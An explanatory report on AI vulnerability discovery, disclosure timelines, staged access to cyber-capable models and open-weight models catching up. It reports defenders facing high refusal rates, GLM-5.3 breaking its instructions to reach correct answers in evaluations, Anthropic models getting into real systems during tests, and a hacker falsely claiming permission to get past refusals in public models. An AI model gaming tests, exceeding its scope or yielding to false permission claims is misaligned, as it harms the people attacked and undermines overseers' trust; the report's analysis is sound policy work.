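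Finding flaws has sped up much more than fixing them. On CyberGym, a test of finding known vulnerabilities, the best language models' scores rose from under 20% at the start of 2025 to more than 85% in 2026, according to Anthropic. Models can also write patches, but people still write most of the patches in the curl project.

Curl's experienced team has received hundreds of vulnerability reports within a few months, all produced with some help from AI. Stenberg wrote of the project's strategy, "We aim to not drown." On 26 October the project began handling low- and medium-severity flaws in public, partly in the hope that volunteers would help. Stenberg admitted that this gives attackers slightly longer to exploit the flaws, but he saw no way to avoid it.

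Curl nevertheless dealt with most of its OSS Scanner reports quickly. When Stenberg wrote about them later in November, the team had addressed all but 11 of the 41 real problems. A project with capable maintainers who have asked for the reports can evidently do much better than 12.4%.

Cornelißen's own AI-assisted service, KIberschutz, has reported 120 flaws to 15 open-source projects, which have fixed 80% of them. He attributes this to checking every finding and including reproducible evidence before a maintainer sees it. The figures are self-reported, and an average of eight reports per project is much easier to handle than the 45 that curl received in one email. Still, they suggest that Anthropic might get a larger share of its reports fixed by sending fewer, better-checked ones, though this would lengthen the queue of flaws that maintainers don't know about.

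Delays in reporting flaws are becoming riskier. In June VulnCheck asked how many flaws in Anthropic's queue attackers would find and use before Anthropic reported them. Anthropic partly accepted this concern on 16 November. Its *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) explains that the old 90-day window was based on the assumption that others were unlikely to find the same bug soon, which is no longer true. This is the main reason for the 30- and 45-day targets that start in January.

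A shorter deadline makes a report more urgent, but CalRead's volunteer has no more time to work on it. Anthropic has promised to include a patch where possible and to agree on a manageable pace with a project before sending it many reports. If a maintainer doesn't respond, Anthropic will try to involve an outside coordinator after 15 days instead of 30. It will also allow more time for flaws that can't be fixed quickly, such as those in critical infrastructure or in a technical standard that many programs share.

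Anthropic has still not published some high- and critical-severity flaws that it reported to maintainers more than 90 days ago, though its policy called for doing so. In November it began giving those maintainers another 30 days, after which it will publish the reports on its dashboard. Outsiders should then be able to see how many serious flaws Anthropic reported months ago and which of them still have no patch.

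## Does staged access keep defenders ahead of attackers?

Staged access gave some defenders a lead of only about five months. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, and by early September anyone could download GLM-5.3, a Chinese model that built exploits almost as often as Mythos Preview in one test.

The argument for staged access is that defenders who get a strong model first can fix the worst flaws before attackers have a comparable one. In June Anthropic went further and said it hoped to bring about "a permanent advantage for defenders".

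Staged access keeps defenders ahead only if they repair flaws before attackers catch up and comparable models stay out of attackers' hands long enough for those repairs. The people whose repairs protect everyone else also have to get through the vetting.

Five months is plenty of time for Mozilla, which fixed 271 Firefox flaws in one release, but open-source maintainers had patched only about one in eight of the flaws Anthropic reported to them. Five months would barely be enough for CalRead. If Mythos Preview found the CalRead flaw on 1 May, an outside firm confirmed it on 1 July and the volunteer released a patch on 1 September, attackers would get GLM-5.3 at about the time the patch came out, when several thousand clinics still had to install it.

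### How far behind are open models?

GLM-5.3 is an *open-weight* model, which means its developer has published its weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. Anyone can download, run and modify it. The developer can't see what people do with their copies, ban anyone or take the model back.

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* gives the most careful estimate of the gap. The institute tested GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026. The model did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier, on 70 tasks that each test a single cyber skill. It got as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older, in the 32-step attack on a simulated company network. AISI had measured a gap of 6 to 10 months in 2025, so open models were catching up.

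Other estimates are similar. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation also compared GLM-5.2's cyber abilities to those of Opus 4.6 in its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons* gives a lag of 5.7 months for the older GLM-5.

For general AI ability, Epoch AI estimates that the gap has averaged 4 months since January. *How far behind are open models?* found a gap of 4 to 6 months on public tests but 8 to 10 months on private ones. Developers can prepare their models for public tests, which may make open models look stronger than they are.

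A lead of a few months matters more when models improve quickly. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports AISI's February estimate that the length of cyber tasks models could complete was doubling every 4.7 months. At that rate, a model with a lead of 4 to 7 months could complete tasks roughly 1.8 to 2.8 times as long. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded this trend, and AISI warned that the gap it had measured couldn't predict whether open models would make the same jump.

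Kimi K3, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, closed part of the gap with the leading US models over the summer. TechInformed reports that it completed a simulated network attack in British and American government tests, though it reached only step 17 on average. GLM-5.2 averaged 11 steps and the leading US models averaged 28.5. Mythos Preview had averaged 22 in April.

Kimi K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench, according to CAISI. That is close to the 34% Anthropic measured for GPT-5.5 and less than half of Mythos Preview's 69%, although CAISI and Anthropic may have used different settings.

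### GLM-5.3 catches up with Mythos Preview

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August but held back the weights. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, the company spent two weeks on safety evaluation with vetted security partners before publishing the weights. This was also staged access, but two weeks is hardly enough time to confirm a batch of flaws, let alone fix them.

GLM-5.3 built exploits in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview (Blanco 2026, *GLM-5.3*). *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, which Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) wrote for Anthropic on 29 September, says that Glasswing had given defenders a head start over malicious actors, but that comparable models "have now arrived". In June Anthropic had expected many rivals to reach this level within 6 to 12 months, but the first open-weight model to do so took about three.

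Anthropic's restricted models had also improved by then. Mythos 5.1, released on 1 September, produced 222 complete exploits in 410 runs of ExploitBench. If the conditions were the same, it succeeded more than four times as often as GLM-5.3. Defenders with the newest model therefore still had an advantage, but attackers could now use a model roughly as capable as the one Glasswing's partners had in April. This made any unpatched flaw that Mythos Preview could find more dangerous.

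GLM-5.3's safeguards are weak. In simulated tests, Fasano and colleagues bypassed them 64% to 100% of the time with simple techniques that failed against Claude models with safeguards. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and benefits from this comparison, but the nonprofit SaferAI reached a similar conclusion about the previous version, which refused none of SaferAI's offensive cyber tasks, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

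An outside test by Irregular also supports the view that GLM-5.3 is a capable attacker. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the model succeeded in some multi-stage attacks. In separate evaluations, the model broke its instructions to get the right answers, which is a reason to be careful with its scores on tests that nobody watches closely.

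High benchmark scores also don't mean that an attacker has a ready supply of new flaws. noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026) cites the research behind CyberGym, one of the tests Z.ai cited, where 759 crashes yielded only nine confirmed zero-days after people checked them. Attackers have to sort through crashes too, but they can stop at one useful flaw, while a maintainer has to deal with all of them.

### Can developers remove the hacking skills?

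Moonshot tried a different precaution with its next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, by removing material about cyberattacks from the training data. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the model's score on a hacking test fell from 90.5% to 81%. The previous Kimi model had scored 33%. Moonshot published the new weights in November.

The precaution removed about a sixth of the improvement over the previous model. Most of the remaining 48 points probably came from better programming and reasoning, which would fit Anthropic's explanation of how Opus 5 became good at cyber tasks. Developers may be unable to build a strong programming model without also making it fairly good at hacking.

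Removing the material may still be more durable than training a model to refuse. Newsroom America's *Anthropic Warns Z.ai's GLM-5.3 Poses Cyberattack Risk* (2026) reports that researchers have found it surprisingly easy to retrain an open model to comply with harmful requests. An attacker trying to undo Moonshot's precaution would have to teach the model what it never learned, which is probably harder.

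A model's size also gives some protection. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026) reports that Moonshot describes Kimi K3.1 Pro as a model in the 3-trillion-parameter class, which is far too large for an ordinary computer. But attackers can rent hardware, and open models are cheap to run. AISI estimated that one long attempt at its simulated network cost $46 with GLM-5.2, compared with about $85 with Opus 4.6.

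Moonshot's restraint was voluntary, and other developers may not copy it. *Red Lines* (2026), a report on Chinese AI and American security, counted at least seven Chinese developers that release capable open-weight systems. If any one of them publishes a model with strong hacking skills, attackers everywhere will have access to it.

### OpenAI's restricted models

How well staged access works also depends on what other frontier AI companies do. OpenAI criticized Anthropic for limiting access to Mythos, then on 30 April restricted its own GPT-5.4-Cyber to verified defenders, according to AppSec Santa, a newsletter about software security.

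A week later OpenAI offered GPT-5.5-Cyber to selected defenders of critical infrastructure. *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) explains that OpenAI trained the model mainly to refuse less, not to be more capable. In one example, the ordinary GPT-5.5 refused to write an exploit for a published flaw. The version of GPT-5.5 for vetted defenders wrote one but refused to use it on a live website, while GPT-5.5-Cyber was willing to do so. The Decoder judged GPT-5.5-Cyber roughly level with Mythos on tests of attack skills, so within about a month Anthropic no longer had a clear lead over its main American rival.

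OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber rules govern access to Daybreak, its program for defenders. In August the company expanded Daybreak and gave it two tiers. Daybreak Blue gives defenders OpenAI's general models without the outer filters that screen cyber requests. Daybreak Red adds models trained for security work, starting with GPT-5.6-Cyber.

OpenAI tested how often its models would carry out requests for advanced attack work, such as chaining exploits together. It reports that GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95.0% of them and GPT-5.5-Cyber 57.3%. The general model completed 1.5% with its filters on and 2.0% under Daybreak Blue, the lower access tier, so joining that tier makes almost no difference for this kind of work. Anthropic's Defense Access was similarly restrictive, blocking 46 of 50 attack tasks.

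OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber, its strongest security model so far, on 5 November. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders and Rates It Critical* (2026), in OpenAI's own tests the model built working exploits for 948 of the 1,724 Linux flaws it reproduced, while GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier general model, built them for 166 with the same harness.

OpenAI rates its new model's cyber abilities as Critical, a level GPT-5.6-Cyber did not reach. In August, the company had delayed Astra, the general model that the new one is based on, after Astra reached the same level in safety testing, as reported in Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026).

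At first, only a small number of approved customers could use GPT-6 Cyber, according to Shao (2026) in *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm*. OpenAI writes in *GPT‑6 Cyber* that it trained the model to stay within the scope that researchers set. This training matters for accidents like the one Anthropic disclosed in July, when its models got into real systems during tests.

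GPT-6 Cyber also found 81 previously unknown Firefox flaws that Mozilla rated as high severity, even though Mozilla had fixed 180 flaws of that severity in April after scanning with Mythos Preview. This weakens the hope that defenders can gain a permanent advantage. Some of the 81 may be in newer code, but November's models evidently still found serious flaws in a browser that had been well secured against April's models.

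Idaho National Laboratory, a US government research center, compares trying to stay ahead of attackers to running on a treadmill that AI has made faster. Mozilla is more hopeful, arguing that the supply of flaws is finite. Both may be right about different software. A heavily tested browser could eventually have few serious flaws left, while a hospital's old booking system may never be tested as thoroughly.

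### How the two access programs compare

Anthropic gives every tier of its program the same models and varies what it blocks, while OpenAI keeps its specialized models for the higher tier. An individual in Anthropic's lowest tier can use Mythos 5.2 for defensive work, but GPT-6 Cyber is available only to organizations that already have Daybreak Red and get further approval, according to TrustList's *GPT-6-Cyber*. GPT-6 Cyber also costs two and a half times as much per token as Mythos 5.2.

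| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Individuals | Can apply for both tiers, but not for GPT-6 Cyber | Can apply only for Defense Access |
| Lower tier | General models without the outer cyber filters | All current models, including Mythos 5.2, with most attack work blocked |
| Higher tiers | Models trained for security work | The same models with fewer blocks |
| Work for clients | Tests of clients' systems with permission; no use in customers' products (June rules) | Services and some products, with separate approval |
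| Oversight | Identity checks, monitoring, legal statements | Identity or business checks, and data retention or automated monitoring |
| Individual logins | Hardware security keys required since 1 September | Phishing-resistant login required from 15 December |

OpenAI's June rules, set out on a support page, also barred members from reselling their access. Those rules predate the two tiers introduced in August and may have changed. Neither program automatically exempts members from data retention.

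The two programs admit some of the same organizations. Escape, which sells automated penetration testing, joined both within two days. It uses different models, including open-weight ones, for different parts of its work, so it would still have models to use if either company withdrew its approval.

A lone researcher can also pass vetting quickly. In the spring, Claude Code refused to help the researcher who writes AppSec Santa analyze malware that searched victims' computers for access to AI coding tools, including Claude Code. The researcher applied to the Cyber Verification Program at noon, citing published research, and had approval by 3:27 p.m. Claude then answered the same question in detail.

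The approval suggests that a public record of security work can substitute for a corporate security department when applying. But one fast approval doesn't show how often the program turns away good applicants, and a three-and-a-half-hour review can't be very deep.

Maintainers who never apply are harder to reach. *Gating GPT-6 Cyber buys time but shifts the risk* (O'Shei, 2026) argues that vetted access protects companies that can afford it, while independent maintainers are left "on the receiving end of automated discovery tools". Anthropic's individual access and OSS Scanner partly answer this criticism, since CalRead's volunteer could now use Mythos or ask for free scans, but neither gives the volunteer more time to deal with the results.

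### What have attackers done with AI?

Attackers were already using AI successfully before Mythos existed. In late 2025 Anthropic disclosed an espionage campaign in which attackers used Claude to automate 80% to 90% of their operations, according to *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons*. According to the same page, the 2026 International AI Safety Report found stronger evidence of real harm from AI in cybersecurity than in any other area.

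A case from June shows how little skill an attacker may need. *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) describes a single hacker who used Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 in partly automated attacks on at least 14 companies. The security firm OALABS Research obtained his files and found that he often gave Claude only vague instructions and left the technical details to it. He also carelessly edited his own résumé on a server he used for the attacks.

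The hacker told the models that he had permission to test the companies. In more than 1,000 sessions, GPT-5.2 flagged one violation of its rules and Opus 4.5 flagged nine, and he got around each refusal. Both models were available to the public, so limiting access to Mythos would not have stopped him. The case does support checking identities before loosening safeguards, because lying about permission is much harder when applicants must provide a contract, a testing record or a government ID.

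The cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes countries (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) warned the same month that AI was increasing "the speed, scale, and sophistication of cyber threats". Uren reads the warning as an admission that governments can no longer keep these abilities away from malicious users.

Attackers may start exploiting flaws sooner after they are disclosed. In tests, Mythos has turned security patches into working exploits within hours, which suggests how short the time between disclosure and attack could become. The cases above don't measure how much that time has shrunk in real attacks. An attacker with a model still needs a reachable target, and some criminals will keep using stolen passwords because that is easier.

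There is little public evidence so far that open models have caused a wave of serious attacks. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert, whom Blanco cites, says that by 6 October, more than a month after GLM-5.3's weights came out, nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to the model. Lambert thinks this weakens the case for banning open models.

It counts against the most alarming predictions, but a month is a short time. Investigators often take longer to reconstruct an intrusion, and an open model makes their job harder. Anthropic was able to discover the 2025 campaign because the attackers were using its service, and OALABS learned about the lone hacker because he was careless. A competent criminal who ran GLM-5.3 on a private server would leave no records with an AI company.

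### Is the release too narrow or too wide?

People who want faster release can argue that restrictions now mostly affect honest users. An attacker can download GLM-5.3, while a security analyst at a small hospital has to apply for Mythos and may still have requests blocked. Axios reported in August that many defenders were getting high refusal rates from all the leading models. Uren calls keeping dangerous models away from bad actors "an unwinnable battle" and wants governments to concentrate on securing government and company systems.

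The main reply is that the restricted models are still much better at building exploits than GLM-5.3. Releasing Mythos 5.2 without safeguards would give attackers in one day an improvement they might otherwise wait months for. AISI describes this delay as preparation time. A company can also loosen its safeguards gradually and tighten them again if something goes wrong, but nobody can recall a downloaded model.

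Others could reasonably think that even the present release is too wide. Anthropic's Red Team Access blocked no attacks in the company's own test, so criminals have a reason to steal any approved account. OpenAI is giving customers a model that it rates at the Critical level. If one determined group obtained such a model, the damage could outweigh the benefit of admitting another hundred testing firms.

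The companies respond that narrow access leaves too many systems undefended. Waiting also has limited benefit if open models catch up within about six months.

The evidence supports different answers for finding flaws and building exploits. The case for wide release is strong for finding flaws, because Opus 5 was already nearly as good at it as Mythos 5 in August and open models are close behind. The restricted models still have a large lead in building exploits, so identity checks there keep a valuable capability from attackers for a while. Anthropic moved in this direction in October, when it let anyone use its public models to look for vulnerabilities in their own code.

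### Who decides who counts as a defender?

Anthropic decides who may use Mythos and also sells Claude Security, which runs on it. A rival scanner company might worry that its application will be treated less favorably than a customer's. Anthropic also warns about the dangers of GLM-5.3, a free alternative to its own paid models. Elizabeth Seger of the Tony Blair Institute, a policy organization, says the clearest argument for open models is preventing a mass concentration of power, according to Newsroom America.

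Anthropic's interests don't make its warning false, and CAISI, which doesn't sell models, also found GLM-5.3 more capable at cyber tasks than any other open-weight model. Supporters of open models have interests too. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, wants more American open models, and Nvidia sells the chips that would run them. A stronger objection to Anthropic's role is the lack of outside checks. Applicants can now read the requirements, but no independent body hears appeals or publishes how many applications Anthropic rejects and why.

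Putting a government in charge would solve part of this problem, since officials don't profit from Claude subscriptions and voters can replace the people who appoint them. But foreign defenders can't vote in US elections. In June the US export order cut off every organization using Mythos 5, and the first group to get it back was entirely American.

An open-weight model has a clear advantage for defenders in that position. The Spanish water company could run GLM-5.3 on its own servers, keep its code private and continue using the model whatever Anthropic or the US government decided. GLM-5.3 is weaker than Mythos 5.2, but anyone attacking the company's pumps would also have a weaker tool unless they had stolen access to something better.
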